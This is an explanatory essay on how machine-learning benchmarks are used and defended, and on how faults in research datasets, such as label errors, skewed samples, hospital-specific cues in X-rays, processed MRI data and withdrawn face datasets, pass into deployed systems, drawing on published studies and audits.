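Reviewers give authors little reason to choose less familiar datasets. Wagstaff surveyed the 152 papers published only at the 2011 International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences. Of the 148 with experiments, 55 used datasets from the UCI archive, a long-standing public collection, and 34 used only UCI or synthetic data. Only one paper interpreted its results in the context of the data's original field. According to Wagstaff, reviewers did not ask why authors had chosen a dataset, which kinds of error were common or whether an improvement would matter to anyone outside machine learning. The survey covers one conference in one year, so it cannot show whether reviewing has since changed.

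Researchers gain prestige both by using a well-known dataset and by making one. Branford and Kraft point out that a good score on a famous benchmark brings a research group citations, downloads and trust, even if a less famous test would suit the problem better. Koch and colleagues expect this to favour the already successful, since each paper that uses a benchmark raises the standing of the institution that made it. Companies also have commercial reasons to use famous benchmarks, and technology executives now quote MMLU scores in presentations to shareholders.

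Finally, researchers get less credit for building a dataset than for inventing a method. The NeurIPS conference responded by adding a track for papers about datasets and benchmarks. Koch and colleagues welcome the track but doubt that rewarding new datasets will be enough, because researchers already create many that few others use. They also want funding for people at poorer institutions to build high-quality datasets.

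### Why known errors stay in place

Researchers also keep using labels with known errors because, if they switched alone, they could not compare their models with the published scores of earlier ones. Most papers still use ImageNet's 2012 labels, although Beyer and colleagues published reassessed ones in 2020.

For example, in the 2026 relabeling, SigLIP2 leads EfficientNetV2 by 0.2 points under the new labels but trails it by about 1.3 under the old ones. A paper that compared SigLIP2's score under the new labels (88.43%) with EfficientNetV2's score under the old ones (87.07%) would report a lead of 1.4 points. To avoid this mistake, the researcher would have to rerun every earlier model under the new labels, which is impossible for models whose developers never released them.

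Each researcher therefore has a good reason to keep using the old labels as long as everyone else does, even if most would prefer the new ones. Switching also seems less urgent because correcting the labels has barely changed the overall ranking of ImageNet classifiers.

Errors are easier to remove when one organisation maintains the test. Epoch AI, for example, published a corrected version of FrontierMath, and the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, which tests AI agents on command-line tasks, proposed fixes for 22 tasks. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used those fixes to check an AI auditor for finding faulty tasks. Excluding a few routine issues, the fixes addressed 21 issues, and the auditor found 14 of these without seeing the fixes.

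The auditor also flagged major faults in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The true share may be lower, because on two science benchmarks only 50% and 41% of the auditor's findings fully matched experts' lists of known faults, although those lists may be incomplete. Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores on Terminal-Bench 2 by 9.6%, so repairing even a well-maintained benchmark makes new scores somewhat less comparable with old ones.

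### What a shared test makes possible

A shared benchmark is useful only if many researchers use it. Koch and colleagues accept that some concentration on one benchmark is necessary and healthy, because researchers need time to find out whether it is good and to agree on what it measures.

The statistician David Donoho, whom Lotfi and colleagues cite, calls the main benefit "frictionless reproducibility". When researchers publish their data and code and compete on the same test, others can rerun a result, check it and try to improve on it without having to trust the person who produced it, agree with their theory or wait for a journal to review it. Poorer institutions can take part because richer ones have paid for the data.

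Shared tests can also overturn a field's expectations about which approaches work. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts how, in 1987, DARPA's first speech benchmark showed that the most advanced AI could not beat simple statistical methods. In 2012, AlexNet's win on ImageNet showed the strength of neural networks, which much of the field had neglected. Anybody could compare the error rates, so supporters of neural networks did not have to win an argument about how intelligence works.

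In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt agrees that benchmarks narrow research, invite gaming, reinforce social biases and depend on poorly paid labour, but still defends them as "the mistake that made machine learning". The field advanced even though researchers put their test data on the internet, against statisticians' advice to keep it locked away. Hardt attributes this largely to the stability of model rankings, which mostly hold on new data even though the scores change.

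### Whether repeated use wears out a test set

Statisticians advise keeping the test data independent of the model. When researchers look at test scores, change their models and test again on the same data, they may choose models that suit those particular examples by luck. This is called adaptive overfitting.

In an extreme case, somebody could submit 1,000 sets of random answers to a test with 10,000 yes-or-no questions. By chance, about half of the sets will score slightly above 50% and half slightly below. The submitter then reverses every answer in the low-scoring sets and takes a majority vote of all 1,000 sets on each question. The vote will score about 60% on this test but only 50% on any other, because the original answers were random.

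When researchers use earlier test scores to choose new models, the worst-case error grows in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of models tested and n is the number of test examples. If they choose all the models before seeing any scores, the error is only on the order of √(log k / n). For 1,000 models and ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the two formulas give roughly 14 and 1.2 percentage points, leaving out constant factors. An error of 14 points would make most published comparisons on ImageNet meaningless.

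Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, looked for overfitting in 120 competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best model for a dataset. Kaggle splits each test set into a public part and a private part. Competitors see their public scores throughout the competition but their private scores only at the end. If competitors were overfitting, their public scores would be higher than their private ones.

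Roelofs and colleagues found little sign of overfitting in Kaggle competitions. In the 34 competitions that used accuracy, most average differences between public and private scores were within two points, and either score was about as likely to be higher. Of the five competitions with larger gaps, one had a non-random split, three had very small test sets, and one had data from only seven people. The best submissions showed slightly more overfitting, but the effect was around one point even in competitions with tens of thousands of submissions. The researchers suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against overfitting.

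Researchers have proposed several reasons why the worst case does not happen, including that few people try to exploit the test set as the cheat does and that models resemble each other. Mania, Miller and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet classifiers in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. A test set that happens to favour one model therefore tends to favour similar models too, so testing another one adds little chance of a misleading win.

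Feldman et al. (2019) prove in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that the worst-case error from reusing a test set is smaller when there are more classes. For 1,000 models and ImageNet's 1,000 classes, their formula gives roughly 2 points instead of 14, again leaving out constant factors.

These results answer one objection to using the same test set for years, but they don't rule out other faults in it. Kaggle's public and private examples come from the same collection, so a model that learns the labelers' mistakes or a shortcut scores higher on both. Competitions also don't show what happens when a language model has seen the test questions in its training data. Hardt cautions that many language model benchmarks combine several tasks into one ranking, and that adding weak models to such a benchmark can change the order of the strongest ones.

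### Where critics and defenders disagree

Much of the criticism concerns what people claim from a score. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, object to treating a few datasets as tests of general abilities such as "visual understanding". They compare such benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street book that is said to contain everything in the world, although any museum is finite and somebody chose what to put in it. They do not deny that benchmarks are useful. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 language model benchmarks, more than half of which used a contested definition of the ability they were supposed to measure or did not define it.

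Hardt's defence does not contradict this, because it relies on rankings and treats the scores themselves as unreliable. In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo explains why the two sides still misunderstand each other. Policy researchers want a score to certify that a system is ready for use, while machine learning researchers want it to guide their next improvement. A benchmark can guide improvement without certifying readiness. The critics' disagreement here is with people who present an MMLU score as proof of general competence.

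Researchers disagree more about whether improvements on a benchmark matter elsewhere. Hardt writes that the better a model is on ImageNet, the better it is on other data. Wagstaff argues that an accuracy figure means little unless we know what the model is for, since 80% might be enough for classifying irises, but a person about to eat a wild mushroom would want at least 99%. The archive that Wagstaff criticised also contains medical data from the Akimel O'odham, an Indigenous community in Arizona with high rates of diabetes. Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2020) report in *Data and its (dis)contents* that researchers have used this data thousands of times as a practice problem, while the community saw no significant fall in obesity or diabetes from the studies it took part in. In the experiments described earlier, large advances mostly carried over to new data, which supports Hardt, but small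 ones often did not help on specialist datasets, which supports Wagstaff.

Researchers also disagree about whether benchmarks hold back new ideas. Benjamin Recht, whose team rebuilt ImageNet's test set, compares machine learning to a giant genetic algorithm that "fixates on goals where hill climbing is possible", meaning goals that researchers can approach in small, measurable steps. Lotfi and colleagues give two historical examples. Around 2000, support vector machines, a rival to neural networks, seemed stronger on the benchmarks of the time, so much of the field moved away from neural networks. Researchers had tried neural networks for translation by 1997, but older statistical systems dominated for years because the available data, software and computers suited them.

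Defenders of benchmarks can also cite this history, because benchmarks eventually showed that neural networks were better in both fields. Faster computers and larger datasets may also explain the delay better than benchmarks do. Lotfi and colleagues point out that the 2014 paper on generative adversarial networks, a method for producing images, did not claim to beat existing methods and received a skeptical review. But the conference accepted it, so it is weak evidence that benchmark culture shuts out unusual work. Examples are unlikely to settle this dispute because nobody can observe how the field would have developed without benchmarks.

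Critics and defenders also differ on the remedy. Hardt wants to give benchmarks a stronger scientific basis. Paullada and colleagues warn that fixing datasets one at a time will become a game of "dataset whack-a-mole" as long as the field measures progress mainly by scores. They cite a visual question-answering benchmark that was rearranged to stop models from exploiting patterns in the answers. Other researchers found that randomly generated answers did well on the rearranged version. Paullada and colleagues want smaller, more carefully collected datasets and accept that these will cost more.

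Finally, critics object to how much influence a few organisations have over what the field measures. Koch and colleagues found that companies, the US military or the Chinese government were the only funders of four of the eight leading face recognition datasets. Branford and Kraft argue that benchmark culture harms smaller laboratories and marginalised researchers even when each person's choices are defensible. They also describe how OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath and agreed with Epoch AI not to disclose this until OpenAI announced its o3 model, which it promoted partly with the model's FrontierMath score.

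There is strong evidence that a few institutions make the most popular datasets, but less evidence that they steer research towards their own interests. Koch and colleagues say that showing such steering was beyond the scope of their study. The FrontierMath case shows a conflict of interest, but not how common such arrangements are.

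## How dataset faults pass into deployed systems

A fault in a research dataset can affect people who have never heard of the dataset. It can reach them by several routes:

| Route | What passes on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a downloaded model | everything the model learned, including wrong patterns | a hospital fine-tunes an ImageNet network on its X-rays |
| Reusing the data | the examples and their labels | a team crops people out of old camera footage to make a new test |
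| Copying a design | a method that scored well | a scanner maker adopts the method with the lowest published error |
| Trusting a score | a number | a firm advertises its accuracy on a famous set of faces |
| Labeling with a model | the model's mistakes, now recorded as labels | software reads doctors' reports and labels the X-rays |

The argument that dataset faults harm people through downloaded models depends on a chain of claims:

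1. A dataset has a fault.
2. A model trained on the dataset learns the fault.
3. The fault survives when somebody fine-tunes the model for a new task.
4. The new task includes cases on which the fault causes errors.
5. Nobody tests for those errors before people rely on the system.

All five claims must be true for a fault to cause unnoticed errors this way. If each held 80% of the time, given the ones before it, only about a third of faults would do so. There is good evidence that datasets have faults and that models learn them, so the argument depends mostly on the last three claims. The other routes have fewer steps. A company that trains its product directly on a faulty dataset skips fine-tuning, and a benchmark score can mislead a buyer even if the model never trained on the benchmark.

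### Whether fine-tuning removes an inherited fault

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, use a simple linear classifier to explain how a fault can survive. The classifier multiplies each feature of a picture by a weight, adds the results into a score s, and turns s into a probability σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). For a training example with features x and label y (0 or 1), training changes the weights in proportion to

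(σ(s) − y) · x.

If a feature is zero in every fine-tuning example, fine-tuning doesn't change its weight. Suppose pretraining gave the feature "yellow square in the corner" a weight of 3. If none of the fine-tuning pictures has a yellow square, the weight is still 3 afterwards. A yellow square in a user's picture could then raise its score from −1 to 2, which raises the probability from 27% to 88%.

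Salman and colleagues tested whether a bias in a pretraining dataset persists after a network is fine-tuned on other data. They added a yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog pictures, trained a network on the altered dataset, and fine-tuned it on several other datasets that contained no squares. Then they measured how often adding a square to a correctly classified picture made the model get it wrong. Networks pretrained on the altered dataset were consistently more sensitive to the square than networks pretrained on ordinary ImageNet. The effect was larger when the team retrained only the last layer, a common way to save computing time, but it remained when they retrained the whole network.

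They then added squares at random to pictures of every class in the fine-tuning data, so that a square no longer predicted the class. Retraining the whole network on these pictures removed the fault, but retraining only the last layer did not fully remove it.

Pretrained models can also carry over accidental associations from their training data. ImageNet models associate a yellow circle with tennis balls and a mesh pattern with chain-link fences. CIFAR-10 has neither class. When Salman and colleagues pasted these patterns onto CIFAR-10 test images, the predictions of models pretrained on ImageNet shifted towards particular classes. The predictions of models trained only on CIFAR-10 hardly changed.

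Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, are more optimistic. They pretrained one network to tell men from women, so that it would rely heavily on gender, and three others on attributes such as wearing a hat. They then fine-tuned all four on 1,024 photographs of celebrities to recognise 11 other attributes. The gender-trained network was no more biased than the others for seven attributes, but it was more biased for earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes. The extra bias disappeared when they fine-tuned on enough photographs, about 512 for earrings and 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

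Wang and Russakovsky also changed the mix of the fine-tuning pictures. In one test, women made up 20% of the people with eye bags, and a popular pretrained network wrongly saw eye bags on men much more often than on women. The team raised women's share in the fine-tuning data, either by using different pictures or by giving some of the existing ones more weight. The table shows how well the model ranks cases (AUC) and the gap between men's and women's false alarm rates:

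| Women's share of people with eye bags | Different pictures: AUC | Gap | Reweighted pictures: AUC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, as in the test set | 0.88 | 46 points | 0.892 | 45 points |
| 30% | 0.88 | 27 points | 0.886 | 34 points |
| 40% | 0.85 | 5 points | 0.86 | 17 points |

A modest change in the mix of training data removed much of the bias with little loss of accuracy. The same approach also helped when kinds of example were missing from the data. Wang and Russakovsky fine-tuned networks on 128 pictures to recognise household objects in Dollar Street, a collection of photographs from homes around the world. With 10% of those pictures from Dollar Street and the rest from COCO, a network pretrained on ImageNet was right 8.4% of the time, and one pretrained on a more geographically diverse dataset was right 13.1% of the time. Raising Dollar Street's share to 20%, or about 13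 more pictures, brought the ImageNet network to 21.7%. That is still low, but the extra pictures improved accuracy more than the more diverse pretraining did.

Wang and Russakovsky suggest that the two studies reached different conclusions because Salman and colleagues froze most layers in some experiments. That explains only part of the difference, since the yellow square also survived when every layer was retrained. The studies agree better when compared by the content of their fine-tuning data. Retraining the whole network on examples that broke the old pattern mostly removed the faults, but they survived when the data contained no such examples. Developers have to know which pattern to break before they can collect those examples, and few would think to check for yellow circles, although gender is an obvious pattern to check.

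Later results are mixed. *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (2023) reweighted language datasets to weaken the link between individual words and answers. Fine-tuned language models still relied on those words in two of the datasets, including SNLI. In a third, only networks trained from scratch relied on them, so pretraining seems to have helped. *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning* (2023) found that two models pretrained on very large datasets kept more of their gender associations, while a small network mostly took on those of the new dataset. *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) found that fine-tuned models relied slightly less on an object's position in the image than models trained from scratch.

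Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, tested whether social bias in the image-and-text model CLIP carries over to systems built on it. They took ten versions of CLIP that were about equally accurate but differed in social bias, and connected each to the same language model to answer questions about pictures and write captions, training only a small network between the two. Across 28 comparisons, they found no reliable relationship between a CLIP model's bias and the finished system's bias. Their explanation is that fitting every CLIP model to the same language model makes them more alike.

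This result doesn't show that such systems are free of inherited bias. With only ten models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant, and the strongest was 0.61, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Comparing the models with each other also can't reveal a bias that all ten pass on equally, and such a shared bias is plausible if they learned from similar web pictures. The measurements also depend on the test pictures. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest on pictures of guitars.

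The evidence so far therefore supports the claim that faults survive fine-tuning under some conditions. The survey *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that most research on this question concerns language. It recommends that developers also reduce bias in the original model, which would help those who don't know what to look for.

### X-ray models that recognise the hospital

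The best evidence that a dataset fault causes errors in a new setting comes from medicine. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital, then tested them on new X-rays from both institutions and from the Indiana University hospital network. About 34% of Mount Sinai's X-rays were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with about 1% at the other two.

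A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the two institutions combined, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Even the 0.931 was misleading, because the network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone, about the same as networks trained on a single institution. Its score on the mixture was higher partly because it could distinguish X-rays from the two institutions.

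A model can reach a high AUC by identifying only the hospital a patient came from. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia ranks above a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting half. Suppose a model ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient. Mount Sinai supplied 91.5% of the pneumonia cases and the NIH supplied 79.9% of the others, so the model orders 0.915 × 0.799 = 73.1% of pairs correctly. In another 25.2% of pairs, both patients come from the same institution, and these ties add 12.6%. The total is an AUC of 0.857, close to the 0.861 that Zech and colleagues measured for this model on their test set.

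Networks could identify which institution an X-ray came from, and one was correct for 99.95% of the NIH's X-rays and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. They did this partly by using the markers on the film that show left and right.

To test whether the different disease rates caused the problem, the team built five training cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each institution. Every cohort had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but the rates at the two institutions varied. In the balanced cohort, the rate was 5% at both, and the network did about as well in Indiana as on its own test set. In other cohorts, one institution had about ten times the rate of the other. Networks trained on those cohorts scored higher than the balanced one on their own test sets, but no higher in Indiana.

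This is strong evidence because the team changed the suspected cause while keeping the method the same. But the estimates for Indiana are imprecise because its X-rays included only 39 cases of pneumonia. The study also simulated a screening task instead of examining a system in clinical use, so it shows that such a model would fail in a new hospital but not that anyone had sold one.

The problem recurred on a larger scale with COVID-19. In 2021, Alex DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks trained to detect the disease in X-rays relied on clues unrelated to it. Many datasets took positive and negative cases from different sources, which made such clues easy to learn. Even a single institution's data can change enough to affect performance. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions* (2024), Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues report that a COVID-19 model had an AUC of 0.76 on one dataset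 and 0.67 on another from the same institution.

Software also made many of the labels in the pneumonia study. The NIH's labels came from a program that searched radiologists' reports for certain statements. For Mount Sinai, people labeled 405 reports, and a program trained on those labeled the rest of the 42,396 X-rays. People labeled Indiana's X-rays from the reports. A program that misreads a phrase does so the same way every time, so a network can learn its mistakes. The labels may also have meant slightly different things at the three institutions, which could explain some of the differences in scores.

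### Commercial face analysis

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested products that companies were already selling. They collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and had a dermatologist classify their skin type. They then ran three commercial programs that label a face as male or female:

| Company | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | All |
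|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

An ordinary benchmark would have hidden much of the problem. IJB-A, a government benchmark intended to be geographically diverse, was 59.4% lighter-skinned men and only 4.4% darker-skinned women. If each group's error rates had stayed the same on that mixture, IBM's overall error would have been about 5.1% instead of 12.1%, and Microsoft's about 2.2% instead of 6.3%.

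Other benchmarks had similar gaps. Labeled Faces in the Wild, long the standard test for face recognition, was an estimated 77.5% male and 83.5% white, so a reported accuracy of 97.35% on it is weak evidence of how well a system recognizes darker-skinned women. Automated collection can add to the skew. The pictures in MegaFace, a set of a million faces, were chosen with a face detector, so any group whose faces the detector tends to miss will also be scarce in the dataset. IJB-A was built without a detector for this reason.

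The audit shows that the products failed and that the companies' documentation reported no accuracy figures on existing gender benchmarks. It doesn't show why they failed, because the companies did not disclose their training data. Buolamwini and Gebru ruled out poor photographs as the explanation by looking at the South African pictures alone, which were of consistent quality and included both lighter and darker faces. The pattern was the same. They suspect that the training data underrepresented some facial features and styles, but an outside test can't confirm this.

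*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019), a follow-up audit, reports that all three companies in the first audit released new versions within seven months, and that their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not tested, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for this group. Public testing thus seems to have led the three companies to reduce these errors in their deployed systems, although the comparison with Amazon and Kairos is not controlled, since nobody had measured their earlier versions.

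Microsoft attributed its classifier's errors to data, writing that such technologies are "only as good as the data used to train them". But it had expanded its training data and improved the classifier at the same time, so either change could explain the better results. Gains on one task may also not carry over to another. When NIST later tested 189 face recognition algorithms that decide whether two photographs show the same person, false matches for Asian and African American faces were often 10 to 100 times as common as for white faces.

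### Scans tested on processed data

Data suitable for their original purpose can become faulty when researchers reuse them, as happened with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) data. An MRI scanner records raw measurements, which a computer converts into a picture. Because scanning is slow, researchers develop methods that reconstruct a good picture from only some of the measurements. Few public databases contain raw measurements, so researchers often download finished pictures and convert them back into measurements.

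Shimron, Tamir and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit data crimes*, show why this makes the methods look better than they are. Many scanners enlarge a picture by surrounding the raw measurements with zeros before converting them into the picture. Converting the finished picture back gives real measurements in the centre, surrounded by artificial ones. Most methods sample the centre more densely, so they get a larger share of the real measurements than the researcher thinks. At a nominal sampling rate of 17% and the usual degree of enlargement, they get 24% or 38% of the real measurements, depending on the sampling pattern.

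In one study, researchers processed copies of raw knee scans in controlled ways and tested three kinds of method. Enlarging the images alone lowered the error by 26% to 42%. JPEG compression also lowered it, and the largest artificial improvement in the study was 48%. The error measure cannot detect the problem because the reference image has gone through the same processing.

The processing can also change which method looks best. With one sampling pattern, the results were:

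| Method | Error, raw data | Error, processed data | Similarity, raw data | Similarity, processed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed sensing, an older method | 0.0131 | 0.0098 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Deep learning | 0.0131 | 0.0081 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

Shimron and colleagues found that compressed sensing and deep learning had the same error on raw data, and that compressed sensing produced pictures slightly more similar to the reference. On processed data, deep learning did better on both measures. The differences in similarity are small, but the gap in error changed considerably. A hospital or manufacturer that relied on published results from processed data could therefore choose the wrong method without using the faulty data. Methods trained on processed data also produced worse pictures from raw data. The researchers did not trace a method from a paper that used processed data into a clinical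 scanner.

### Withdrawn datasets that stay in use

In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Peng, Mathur and Narayanan tested whether withdrawing a faulty dataset closes these routes. They examined 946 papers that cited three face and person recognition datasets or data and models derived from them. Two of the datasets, MS-Celeb-1M (Microsoft's collection of celebrity faces) and DukeMTMC (footage for tracking people across several cameras), had been withdrawn in 2019 after an investigation into how their makers had collected the pictures and how others used them.

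Papers published in 2020 still used MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC after the datasets had been withdrawn. In a 20% sample, Peng and colleagues counted 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of DukeMTMC, mostly through derived versions. The original MS-Celeb-1M was still available from two file-sharing sites, and 20 code repositories offered models already trained on it. Its licence had allowed only non-commercial research, but 18 repositories released models trained on it under licences that allow commercial use. Some users may not have known that they should stop using it, since Microsoft said only that it had removed the dataset because the research challenge was over.

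Copies of a dataset can also become official training data for competitions. According to *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020), a group at Imperial College London offered a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M as training data for a 2019 competition, along with models trained on it.

Tiny Images was an automatically collected dataset of very small pictures for more than 50,000 nouns. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) recounts that the dataset's makers withdrew it after other researchers found categories named with racist and misogynistic slurs. But CIFAR-10, whose pictures came from Tiny Images, remains in wide use.

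Most of these withdrawals concerned privacy, consent and offensive content rather than wrong labels or skewed samples. But if researchers keep using withdrawn datasets, they will probably also keep using uncorrected copies of repaired ones. Cleaning can also introduce new faults. Five of the derived versions of MS-Celeb-1M removed mislabeled faces, and Peng and colleagues ask whether such cleaning removes more people from some groups than others.

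Researchers disagree about whether withdrawing a dataset is desirable. *Multimodal datasets* (2021), an audit of a web collection of 400 million captioned images, argues that closing a dataset after an audit is often a step backwards because it leaves the underlying problems in place. It adds that large private datasets may do more harm because outsiders can't examine them. Peng and colleagues prefer what they call stewardship, in which dataset makers, users and conferences share responsibility for a dataset throughout its life. For example, makers could write licences that cover models trained on the data, and conferences could require authors to check whether a dataset has been withdrawn.

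Another remedy is to obtain people's consent from the start. After the face audits, IBM tried to make training data more diverse with a large set of faces from Flickr, whose users had never agreed to appear in a face recognition dataset. Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark, released in November 2025, instead uses pictures of people who gave informed consent, were paid and can withdraw their pictures. Withdrawal is hard to enforce once others have copied the pictures. A test set built with consent can also reveal a system's faults only if somebody runs the system on it.

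### Whether the data or the algorithm is at fault

In June 2020, a program that turns blurred faces into sharp ones produced a white man's face from a blurred photograph of Barack Obama. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that machine learning systems are biased when their data are biased, and that the same program, trained on pictures from Senegal, would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, then at Google, replied that one can't reduce the harms of machine learning to dataset bias.

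The best evidence for LeCun's position comes from experiments that change only the data. Zech and colleagues kept the network and training method the same and could create or remove the problem by altering the disease rates. Wang and Russakovsky did the same with the eye-bag pictures. A developer who can collect better examples often has a simple and effective remedy.

The best evidence on the other side comes from experiments that keep the data the same and change the method. Retraining the whole network on the same pictures removed the yellow-square fault, but retraining only its last layer did not. Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, argued in a 2021 article that developers' choices, such as how long to train a model and how far to compress it, can greatly change its accuracy on rare cases while barely changing its overall accuracy. The choice of which answers to count also affects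 the reported error rate. After its update, IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, counting only the answers in which its program was at least 99% confident, while the follow-up audit measured 16.97%.

A fault in a deployed system can depend on both the data and the algorithm. Suppose 95% of a dataset's faces are lighter-skinned and 5% are darker-skinned, and a developer is choosing between two designs. The second design is 1 point more accurate on lighter faces and 10 points less accurate on darker ones. Its overall accuracy is higher by 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 points, so a developer who looks only at overall accuracy will choose it. If the two groups were equally large, it would be 4.5 points worse overall and the developer would reject it. The developer would also reject it, without collecting any new pictures, by judging each design on the group for which it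 is least accurate. Either change would prevent the error, so neither the data nor the algorithm is the sole cause. The developer needs to measure each design's accuracy for each group, which requires enough labeled examples of darker faces.

Gebru's objection extends beyond accuracy, because some systems would be harmful even if they worked equally well for everyone. Paullada and colleagues give the example of datasets for predicting sexuality from photographs of faces. A model can score well on such a dataset, but an audit found that one model had learned to recognise stereotypical choices in grooming and self-expression. More balanced data might raise its accuracy, but would not make the prediction meaningful or its use acceptable. In the same month as the exchange between LeCun and Gebru, IBM left the face recognition market and Amazon suspended police use of its product for at least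 a year, although Amazon could have improved the product's accuracy as the audited companies had improved theirs.
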